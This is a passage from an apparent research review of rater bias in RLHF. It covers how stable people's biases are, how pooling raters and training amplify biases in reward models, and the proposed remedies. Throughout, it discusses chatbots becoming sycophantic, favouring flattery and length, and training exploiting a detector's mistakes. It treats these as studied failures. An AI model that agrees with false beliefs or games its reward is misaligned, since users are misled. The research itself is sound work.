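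| Each rater's rank | The size of everyone's bias | A list of the most biased raters, but not the size of the correction |
| Each rater's type | How strongly each type errs | The grouping, with a new estimate of each type's bias |

### How measurement error lowers a retest correlation

Analysts usually measure the stability of ranks with a retest correlation, which is 1 if people keep exactly the same relative positions and 0 if the two sets of results are unrelated. Random error in the measurements lowers it. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, give the standard formula:

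observed correlation = true correlation × σ² / (σ² + σₑ²),

where σ² is the variance of the true bias across people and σₑ² is the variance of the measurement error. The formula assumes that a person's errors on the two occasions are unrelated.

The table shows what a retest would show if no rater's leaning toward length changed. In this hypothetical example, the raters judge equally good answers and have an average leaning of 1. Their leanings have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the simulated classes that Ferrara and colleagues used to test BA-DPO.

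| Votes per rater on each occasion | Typical error of the estimate | Retest correlation | Raters who stay on the same side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 75% |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 86% |

With ten votes per occasion, perfectly stable raters look only moderately stable. In the last column, raters above the average count as one type and those below it as another. Even with 80 votes, 14% of raters appear to switch type, because the estimate for a rater near the average can easily fall on either side of it. A developer could wrongly conclude that these raters had changed.

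### Biases measured three years apart

Stango and Zinman gave 845 American adults the same tests in late 2014 and late 2017. The tests covered the 17 sources of bias in their other work on this panel, but here they counted 25 biases. Eight of the sources can bias people in either of two directions, such as overconfidence or underconfidence, and each direction counted separately.

The share of people with a given bias changed little between the two rounds, by two percentage points on average and seven at most. Across all the biases, 43% of results showed a bias in the first round and 42% in the second.

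Individuals were less stable. On average, 73% of people showed a given bias in both rounds or in neither. Some of that agreement is due to chance. The rarest bias in the study affected 6% of people, and if a random 6% showed it each time, 89% of people would still have the same result in both rounds. The rank correlation between rounds accounts for chance agreement, and it averaged only 0.33, ranging from 0.02 to 0.59. For ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, 72% of people had the same result in both rounds, but the correlation was 0.24.

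Stango and Zinman argue that measurement error explains most of the apparent change. To correct for it, they predicted each bias from the person's other biases, then compared that prediction with the same bias in the other round. A lucky guess on one test should not affect the other tests, so the prediction leaves out much of the random error. The corrected correlations averaged about 0.80, and for 14 of the 25 biases the margin of error included a perfect correlation of 1. By the formula above, a drop from 0.80 to 0.33 would mean that random error makes up about 59% of the variation in a single measurement.

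The correction assumes that a person's errors on different tests are unrelated, but they would be related if the person was tired throughout the first survey. Stango and Zinman think such problems would more likely lower the corrected figure than raise it. The method also relies on the part of each bias that correlates with the person's other biases. Those correlations are weak, and the rest of each bias might be less stable.

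The researchers found little sign that real changes in people's lives explained the raw figures. People with steadier finances, households or well-being did not have steadier biases. Reasoning ability, personality, patience, attitude to risk and demographics together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the average bias, after adjusting for the number of traits, so a developer could not replace a retest with a questionnaire about the rater's background.

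These results support reusing an estimate of a specific bias on the same kind of task, even after a long gap, if the estimate is based on enough data. They don't show that a bias carries over to new tasks, because people took the same tests both times. The results are also for individual biases, and a type that combines several could be less stable than any one of them, since a change in one bias may be enough to move a person to another type.

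### Types that lasted three months

Many studies that sort people into types observe each person only once. Houser and colleagues classified each player as near-rational, fatalist or confused from a single paid game. Players practised in two sessions two days apart, then played once for money. The totals of practice games don't show whether anyone changed type along the way, for example from confused to near-rational. Houser and colleagues suggest using their method to study learning, by having people play for money after different amounts of practice. They also leave open whether fatalism would appear in other games.

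Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, fitted a mixture model to the same people twice. Their types describe social preferences, not errors, but analysts use the same method to find error types. In February and May 2010, students in Zurich made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. In some of the choices, the partner had first done something kind or unkind. The researchers analysed 160 students, after leaving out 14 whose choices were too inconsistent for individual estimates.

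The model found three types in both sessions:

- **Strong altruists**, about 40% of students, would give up 86 cents to raise the partner's payoff by a dollar when they were ahead of the partner, and 19 cents when they were behind.
- **Moderate altruists**, about 50%, would give up 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind.
- **Behindness-averse students**, about 10%, would give up 78 cents to lower the partner's payoff by a dollar when they were behind.

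Of the 160 students, 121 (76%) were in the same type both times. Given the share of students in each type, about 42% would match by chance. The largest types were the most stable. Of the students the model classed as strong altruists in May, 84% had been strong altruists in February, compared with 56.5% for the behindness-averse type. This makes it harder for a developer to track a small group of unusual raters.

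In each session, the model assigned almost every student to a type with a probability close to 1. If those probabilities were right and the types were permanent, almost nobody would have switched, but 24% did. Some students may have changed their preferences. Or something about the day, such as a mood or a rule of thumb, may have affected all of a student's choices. In that case the model's probabilities would be too high, because it treats the 117 choices as separate pieces of evidence. Either way, a near-certain assignment in one session does not reliably predict a student's type three months later.

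The retest also helped determine how many types to allow. With three types, the estimated shares and most preferences did not differ significantly between sessions, whereas the estimates changed significantly with two or four. A developer could use the same check on raters and prefer the number of types that gives similar results in two rounds of data.

Bruhin and colleagues then tested whether the types could predict behaviour in a different task. In ten trust games, a partner could take a risk that benefited the student, who then decided whether to reward the partner at a cost that varied from game to game. Personality, reasoning ability and demographics explained 5.9% of the variation in students' decisions. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 34.9%, and adding separate estimates for each student raised it only to 37.4%. The three types used 12 preference parameters,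 compared with 640 for the individual estimates.

This is good evidence that a type can carry over to a related task. However, the students played the trust games in the May session, and the predictions came from the May estimates, so the test did not show whether a type carries over to a new task after a gap in time. The predictions also failed for the smallest type, the behindness-averse students. They were predicted to reward the partner only by mistake, but when the cost was low or moderate they did so about as often as moderate altruists.

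### Depth of reasoning varies from game to game

Economists disagree about whether people reason to the same depth in different games. In the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without a strategy, a level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. Suppose each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22.

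A low level resembles the planning of the demonstrator who looks only one step ahead. But it isn't always an error, because a player who could reason further may stop at level 1 if they expect the others to guess at random.

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, had people play four undercutting games, in which they chose from a table of payoffs, and six guessing games, in which they tried to guess close to a multiple of their opponent's guess. Players' levels were moderately persistent across the undercutting games, and players also kept their relative positions. Across the guessing games, a player's levels were virtually uncorrelated, even though the games were very similar. Short tests of strategic and general intelligence mostly failed to predict levels in either type of game.

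One check by Georganas and colleagues suggests that many players in the guessing games were not reasoning in levels. The researchers changed the payoffs so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did. Very few players chose it, and the overall pattern of guesses hardly changed. The researchers conclude that people have several rules of thumb and that the game affects which one they use.

Instructions also seem to affect how people play. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of guessing games, researchers gave players longer instructions and tested whether they could work out best responses. Those players' choices exactly matched the level-k model's predictions much more often. If training affects raters similarly, a developer who rewrites the guidelines should re-estimate the raters' types.

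Earlier evidence for fixed levels was weaker than it sounds. Georganas and colleagues describe a 1995 study that classed 35 of 48 players as stable. But the study counted a player as stable even if their choices in a second set of games implied only a 15% probability that they were the type estimated from the first set.

*Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, by Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, tested consistency without relying on a fitted statistical model. The study used five classes of games, each in four versions with different payoffs. In three of the classes, a level-1 player should react to changes in their own payoffs but not to changes in the opponent's. A level-2 player should do the opposite, because the opponent's payoffs affect what a level-1 opponent will do. Within any one of these three classes, only about 20% of people clearly behaved like one level or the other,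 and almost nobody kept to the same level across all three.

The researchers then fitted a model that allowed for random mistakes. It classed 43% of people as drawing a new level for every game, 46% as keeping a level within a class of games but drawing a new one for each class, and the remaining 11% as having a fixed level. Confusion probably doesn't explain the changes, since people rarely chose clearly bad options in the last class of games, when they were most tired. They also tended to reason further when doing so paid more, so the changes were not arbitrary.

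When Cooper and colleagues fitted a model that gave everyone a fixed level, it estimated much more noise in people's choices. A similar problem could affect models of raters. Suppose a rater's leaning toward length is 1 on half of all tasks and 0 on the rest. When two answers are equally good, the rater picks the longer one 73% of the time on the first half and 50% of the time on the rest. A model with one fixed leaning would estimate it at 0.47, which is too low for the first half and too high for the rest.

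The group's behaviour was easier to predict than that of individuals. After fitting their model to four classes of games, Cooper and colleagues could predict the overall spread of choices in the fifth. The mix of levels stayed similar across classes even though individuals changed level. A developer whose raters behaved this way could forecast the average error of a large panel on a new task but could not correct each member's votes.

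Experience can also change the mix of types in a group. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, studied 394 students who played 25 rounds of a repeated cooperation game. Students chose a complete strategy at the start of each round, and in the first and last rounds they also reported what they expected others to choose. More students were level 2 in the last round than in the first, and fewer were level 1. This comparison is at the group level, so it doesn't show which students moved up.

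Reported expectations help because two levels can lead to the same choice. A student who always refuses to cooperate might expect others to choose at random, which is level-1 reasoning, or expect everyone else to refuse, which is level 2. An analyst who saw only the choices couldn't tell which, and could mistake the resulting misclassifications for changes of type. Gill and Rosokha point to a 2012 study that estimated people's levels once from their choices and once from their stated beliefs, and found that the two estimates usually agreed. Levels may therefore describe how a person thinks about one game, even if they don't carry over to the next.

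### Raters who agree on one theme and differ on another

A rater's leaning can also depend on the subject of a text. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators labelled for five moral themes. For the theme of care, an annotator could mark a tweet as expressing care, harm, or neither. The researchers trained a separate language model for each theme to predict each annotator's labels. In the simplest version, every annotator has three numbers that raise or lower the chance of each label. A penalty keeps the average annotator's numbers near zero, so a bias that all annotators share would not show up in them.

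Ren and colleagues examined four annotators who had labelled similar tweets. Two of them often chose "neither" for both care and fairness. The other two resembled each other on care, where both used the harm label more than average and the care label less. But on fairness, one gave fewer positive labels and chose "neither" more often, while the other did the reverse. An analyst who grouped these two by their care labels would therefore mispredict the fairness labels of at least one of them.

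Four annotators are too few to show how common such reversals are. Most of these tweets also have no agreed right answer, so the leanings may be differences in moral outlook rather than errors. But the example shows that a developer should check whether an annotator's error type holds on each new subject before reusing it. Ren and colleagues recommend analysing each theme separately.

Their other results suggest that a fixed leaning toward certain labels doesn't fully explain an annotator's choices, even within one theme. They scored predictions with the F1 measure, which combines the share of a label's uses that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. The average score was 62.6 without any information about the annotator, 66.8 with the three numbers per annotator, and 72.8 when the model let each annotator respond differently to the content of the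 tweet. Annotators therefore seem to differ in which tweets they give a label to, as well as in how often they use it.

### Habits that show up only over many judgments

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found habits that persisted from one item to the next. Four annotators read pairs of sentences, decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained each decision in their own words. One annotator wrote the longest explanations. Another hedged most, with words such as "may" and "could", and chose "neither" most often.

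The researchers tested whether a program could identify who had written an explanation. They turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers and removed the part that reflected the sentences themselves. They then trained the program on 250 items and tested it on 250 others. It identified the right annotator 57.3% of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 explanations by the same person. Averaging helps because the details of each item tend to cancel out while the person's habits remain.

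This shows that people have recognizable habits across many items of the same kind, but not that they make the same kind of mistake. Someone who always writes long explanations can still choose the right label. Developers should judge a rater's type from dozens of judgments rather than a few.

None of these studies shows whether a rater who favours long or flattering chatbot answers this month will still favour them next month. Ren and colleagues compared themes, and Chen and colleagues compared items. The three-day retest of chatbot ratings in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* checked whether people repeated their choices, not whether they kept the same bias.

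### When working conditions change the rater

A rater's judgments may also change while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress or distressing material could change what raters prefer for as long as the conditions last. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, the score of an answer depends on the rater's state s:

P(rater prefers A to B in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

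A reward model trained on all the votes learns from an average over the states raters were in when they voted. If those states move each rater's judgments randomly around their usual judgment, the effect is much like noise. But if long shifts or upsetting material push many raters in the same direction, they create a shared bias that collecting more votes under the same conditions would not remove.

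For example, suppose a rater's leaning toward length is 0.5 at the start of a shift and 1.5 at the end. Between equally good answers, the rater picks the longer one 62% of the time at the start and 82% at the end. If half the votes come from each period, a model with a single leaning for the rater would estimate it at about 0.94, and would correct the early votes too much and the late ones too little.

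Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with predictions and a plan for testing it. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, and less from people who compare chatbot answers. They suggest that strain could carry over if the same workers rotate between these jobs. They propose looking for signs of the effect, such as very quick and strong emotional validation, in the answers of publicly available models. This test is indirect because a chatbot could learn that style for other reasons.

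A developer with access to the original votes could test the idea more directly. Datasets often include the time of each vote, and some identify the rater. The developer could give raters randomly selected pairs at the start and end of a shift, repeat this a few weeks later, and estimate each rater's leaning in each period. A difference between the start and end of shifts would suggest that the leaning depends on the rater's temporary state, while a difference between weeks would suggest a more lasting change. With only ten votes per period, though, even raters who had not changed would have a retest correlation of about 0.56.

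## What do mixed error types do to a reward model trained on everyone?

Most developers train a single reward model on all the raters' feedback, so its score combines their biases. Opposite biases cancel only partly, and a bias that most raters share becomes part of the score. If one kind of response scores somewhat higher as a result, training can make the chatbot give that kind of response nearly every time.

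### Pooling raters with opposite biases

Suppose half of all raters add two points to any answer with a bulleted list, and the other half subtract two. In one pair, the answer with the list is really one point better. Raters who like lists see it as three points better and choose it 95% of the time. Raters who dislike lists see it as one point worse and choose it 27% of the time. Together they give it 61% of the votes, a log-odds of 0.45.

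| Raters | True lead of the answer with the list | Votes for it from raters who like lists | Votes for it from raters who dislike lists | Pooled votes | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | – | – | 73% | 1.00 |
| 50% like lists, 50% dislike them | 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 50% like lists, 50% dislike them | 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% like lists, 20% dislike them | 0 | 88% | 12% | 73% | 0.99 |
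| 80% like lists, 20% dislike them | −1 | 73% | 5% | 59% | 0.38 |

When equal numbers of raters like and dislike lists, the better answer still wins, but its measured lead shrinks by more than half. Unbiased raters would give it 73% of their votes. A liking for lists can raise that share by only 22 percentage points, because it is already close to 100%, while a dislike lowers it by 46. The lead shrinks only in pairs where one answer has a list and the other doesn't. In all other pairs, a one-point lead is still measured as one point, so the pooled reward model measures quality on two different scales.

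If 80% of raters favor lists by 2 points and the other 20% dislike them by as much, an answer with a list gets 73% of the votes against an equally good answer without one. MultiPref's raters also chose much longer answers 73% of the time. That figure fits an 80–20 split between equally strong, opposite biases about length as well as it fits a one-point bias toward length shared by every rater. The majority's bias can also make the worse answer win. An answer with a list has to be about 1.5 points worse before the vote is even, although the raters' average bias is only 1.2 points (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2).

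### How training amplifies a small lead

The chatbot's training includes a penalty, λ, for moving away from the reference model. If training reaches its optimum, a lead of g points multiplies an answer's odds by e^(g/λ). The table shows how often a trained chatbot would use lists if the reference model used them half the time and they made no difference to quality.

| Penalty λ | Lists get 55% of votes | Lists get 73% of votes |
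|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 88% | more than 99.9% |

With λ = 1, the chatbot uses lists as often as raters vote for them. With λ = 0.1, the value in the example of women's names in letters, a slight majority of votes for lists leads the chatbot to use them in a large majority of answers. In the last row of the previous table, where the list makes the answer one point worse, the chatbot would write the worse answer 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the effect is still large. In the simulation by Ferrara and colleagues, an average leaning of about one point toward women's names raised their share from about 50% to 96%.

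Some developers skip this training and have the chatbot write several answers, then show the user the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, also amplifies bias. If half of all answers contain a list and the answers are otherwise equal, any scoring advantage for lists, however small, means the highest-scoring of four answers will contain a list 94% of the time.

### When a minority's error changes the winner

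With three or more answers, pooling can go wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied votes that depend on "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that influences raters but isn't given to the reward model, such as their identity, a cognitive bias, or their instructions. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such votes ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the votes against the others.

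For example, suppose a user states a false belief. Answer A corrects it, answer B agrees with it but is otherwise useful, and answer C agrees with it and is badly written. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C. The other 40% mark down any answer that contradicts the user, so they rank them B, C, A.

| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
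| A, corrects the user | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B, agrees and is useful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C, agrees and is badly written | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats both B and C in pairwise votes, but B has the highest Borda count because every rater prefers it to C. The fitted scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, but B actually gets 40% of the votes against A. If nobody made the minority's mistake, A would win every vote. In this example, the mistake changes the winner when more than a third of raters make it.

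The outcome also depends on which answers the developer includes, since A would win if C were left out. A would also win under a rule that picks the answer a majority prefers to each of the others, and using that rule doesn't require knowing which raters are biased. But neither leaving out C nor changing the rule would help if most raters were biased. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win.

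The theorem assumes that votes are unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and each answer has a separate score. A real reward model is trained on only a few answers to each prompt and has to generalize from them, so it won't match the Borda count exactly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling ranks answers by their average score across raters if raters' departures from the average are independent and have the same spread for every answer. Scattered errors can meet this condition, but a mixture of raters who like lists and raters who dislike them does not, because they disagree more about answers with lists. Even when the condition holds, the average includes any bias that all raters share.

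Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users have high incomes. Suppose including information about a grant for low-income students makes an answer one point worse for 80% of users and ten points better for the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of users vote against the information. The votes would be the same if the 20% were mistaken about its value.

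As a partial remedy, the researchers trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They used a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the unsafe answer higher for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

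This method doesn't require knowing who cast each vote, but it penalizes every kind of disagreement. In the example with the false belief, A is the most disputed answer, because 60% of raters rank it first and 40% rank it last. A cautious developer would therefore be less likely to choose the only answer that corrects the user.

### From agreeable raters to a sycophantic chatbot

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to go along with what the user believes even when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when raters' votes would increase it. They pair answers that agree with a false belief in the prompt with answers that correct it, then average the log-odds of a vote for the agreeing answer across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the pooled votes exactly, a positive average means that agreeing answers get higher rewards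 on average than correcting ones.

Votes pooled from several types of rater usually don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the result still holds if the raters lean strongly enough toward agreement, relative to the error in the fit. For example, if all the vote shares and predictions lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are wrong by two percentage points on average, the average log-odds of a vote for agreement must exceed 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22, or about 56% of votes.

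They also derived how much training changes the share of agreeing answers. In the notation used here,

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share before training. The other terms are averages of e^(r/λ) over the reference model's answers: m₁ over the agreeing ones, m₀ over the correcting ones and Z over all of them. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher than every correcting one, which matches votes of 55% to 45%. With λ = 0.1, a chatbot that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time would do so 65% of the time after training. One that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to 7%. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the chatbot already gives nearly the same kind of answer every time, so training has less to amplify.

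Stronger training can turn a fall in sycophancy into a rise, because e^(r/λ) gives extra weight to the highest scores. In the example above, the two answers that agree with the user, B and C, score less on average than the correction, A, but B scores the most. If the chatbot starts by giving each answer equally often, it agrees with the user 67% of the time. Training with λ = 1 lowers this to 62%, mostly by discouraging C. Training with λ = 0.1 raises it to 95%, nearly all of it B. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained chatbot, would expect sycophancy to fall.

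Shapira and colleagues tested the link between rewards and behaviour using factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. This supports the second half of the theory, that rewards affect behaviour. The experiment didn't measure raters' votes, so it doesn't show how much raters contributed to the higher scores for agreeing answers.

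The researchers suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Some may prefer an answer that feels supportive, and others may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers have not tested this conjecture.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. If every agreeing answer has the same lead of 0.2 points, a penalty of 0.2 keeps sycophancy at its level before training. They prove that the penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the raters, but does need a program that can detect agreement and recognize which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that training could exploit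 this program's mistakes. They did not test the minimal penalty, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing the best of several answers.

### Tracing biases from the votes to the reward model

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for biases in both a reward model's training data and its scores. They examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train several reward models. When only one answer was structured, for example as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

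The researchers tested four reward models trained on Skywork. They used a language model to rewrite answers with more of one feature (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while trying to keep everything else the same. They used 100 questions for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair of answers. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose differently from the majority of the three judges on more than half of the pairs.

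The jargon results fit the pooling account well. A 54.4% share of votes is a log-odds of only 0.18, but a reward model that has learned even a small bonus for jargon will prefer the version with more of it whenever two answers are otherwise equal. For structure, the reward models' preferences were close to people's, so a strong preference for a feature isn't always a sign of error. The evidence for the link to training data is only correlational, because Bharadwaj and colleagues did not remove the imbalance from the data and retrain the reward models from scratch.

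Further training on new pairs, in which the rejected answer had more of the unwanted feature, reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the biggest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the correction went too far.

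Replacing raters with language models might not remove these biases. Shapira and colleagues think their results support using feedback from sources other than people. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three leading language models of early 2025 chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

The simplest remedy is to drop raters who seem unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Dropping the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts.

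No rater judged the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured consistency indirectly. They used three language models to sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores.

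A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as evidence of genuine preferences. Most raters had ratios below 1, and the ratios varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Demographics, political views and psychological traits explained little of the variation, so a developer could not use them to screen raters in advance.

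The ratio can penalize raters for correctly distinguishing more harmful prompts from less harmful ones within a theme. Suppose half the prompts are about weapons and range evenly from a history question to a request for bomb instructions, while the other half are harmless. The table compares three possible raters.

| Rater | Scores for weapons prompts | Scores for harmless prompts | Average score | Inconsistency ratio for weapons |
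|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 for all of them | 10 | 52.5 | 0 |
| Discerning | 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, depending on the danger | 10 | 35 | 0.78 |
| Random | anything from 0 to 100 | anything from 0 to 100 | about 50 | about 1 |

The discerning rater's ratio is closer to the random rater's than to the strict rater's, even though the discerning rater would give every prompt the same score again. A filter that kept only low ratios would keep the strict rater, who treats a history question like a request for a bomb. In another part of their study, Ghafouri and colleagues made this kind of distinction themselves, expecting raters to score a graphic request about cruelty to a cat as more harmful than a milder one.

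The example also suggests another possible reason why less consistent raters gave lower harm scores (the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65). The discerning rater has a higher ratio and a lower average than the strict rater, even though neither rates at random. Some of the dropped raters may have been careless and others discerning, and the ratio doesn't show which were which.

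In a simulation with panels of five, keeping only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. These changes show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

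Repeating some prompts is a fairer test, because it compares a rater's scores for the same item. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to the $5,000 budget of a project with 10,000 ratings. The discerning rater would pass this test, but so would a rater with a stable bias.

### Giving suspect votes less weight

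A developer can also reduce the weight of individual votes, so that a rater who is wrong about one question can still count fully on others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each vote its own beta:

β = σ(k[t − D]),

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold t and the steepness k are settings that the developer tunes. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a vote with D = 0.2 gets a beta of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. If three biased raters oppose one careful rater, the three biased votes together have a weight of about 0.14, compared with 0.95 for the careful vote.

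The main experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. Each question had a less biased answer and a more biased one. The researchers simulated raters who chose the more biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these votes with a fixed beta gave the less biased answer about 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. With a separate beta for each vote, it did so 67.6% of the time, and 53.5% of the time when five out of six votes were biased.

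These gains depended on how accurately the language model estimated D. For the 21 biases on which it was more than 85% accurate, the share of less biased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed beta. For the four on which its accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find those on which the model was usually wrong, and reversed its scores for them. The method therefore needs some correctly labelled examples, though far fewer than it needs votes.

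The experiment does not show how well the method would work with real raters, because the simulated errors were textbook fallacies, which a language model can often recognize, and every question had a known better answer. It compared the method only with fixed and random betas, so it also doesn't show whether setting a beta for each vote works better than replacing suspect votes with the judge's own choice. A judge that favors flattery as the raters do would give flattering votes full weight. Because beta never falls below zero, the method can ignore a biased vote but cannot treat it as evidence for the other answer. If every rater makes the same mistake on a question, the method has no sound votes on that question to learn from.

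### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting the reward for one bias can make the chatbot rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by penalizing length. They trained a small language model with a public reward model and subtracted up to eight points for every 100 tokens in an answer.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
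|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate, although its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because hedges such as "this may depend on" make answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so dropping the hedges avoids the penalty and raises the score.

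Length is also related to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged these people to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

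To tell whether a correction worked, a developer has to look at both the quality of the trained chatbot's answers and their other features.

| Change in true quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

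Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed set of test answers can't reliably distinguish success, with or without a side effect, from overcorrection or substitution. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers but different reference models. Every score calculated from the test answers is the same in all four cases, even if the test includes the answers' true quality, but after training each case ends in a different one of these outcomes. The scores don't reflect the difference because the trained chatbots write answers that aren't in the test.

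A test can make a correction for length bias look more successful than it is. One published correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones. On a set of mathematics problems, all five of the tested reward models favoured longer answers. In one case, picking the highest-scoring answer solved 3.6 percentage points fewer problems than before the correction.

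The researchers recommend training a chatbot, or choosing the best of several answers, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, so that the developer can compare the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had worked without side effects. Even a full comparison would miss changes in features that nobody measured.

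### Which remedies need to know the rater

None of these remedies needs to know a rater's error type in advance, but some need to know who cast each vote.

| Remedy | Needs to know who cast each vote | What else it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping inconsistent raters | Yes | Repeated items, or many ratings on similar items | Keeps raters with stable biases, and the ratio may drop discerning ones |
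| BA-DPO | Yes, to estimate each rater's bias | A declared attribute and a choice of the shared level | Misses undeclared biases |
| PEBS | Yes | Individual ratings | Cannot change which answer ranks higher |
| Cautious scoring | No | A reward model that predicts a range of scores | Penalizes good answers that divide raters |
| Penalty for agreement | No | A detector of agreement with false beliefs | Training may exploit the detector's mistakes |
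| A beta for each vote | No | A judge that recognizes the bias | Fails when the judge shares the bias or cannot see it |
| Penalty for length | No | A way to measure length | Can strengthen another bias |

To treat groups of raters differently, a developer has to know the raters' types or infer them. MiCRo infers types from anonymous votes but needs context about the user to choose between them. If a developer knew which raters liked lists and which disliked them, they could easily undo the shrinkage in the first example by averaging the two groups' log-odds. These are 3 and −1, so their average is 1, the answer's true lead. Averaging the votes before taking the log-odds gives only 0.45.

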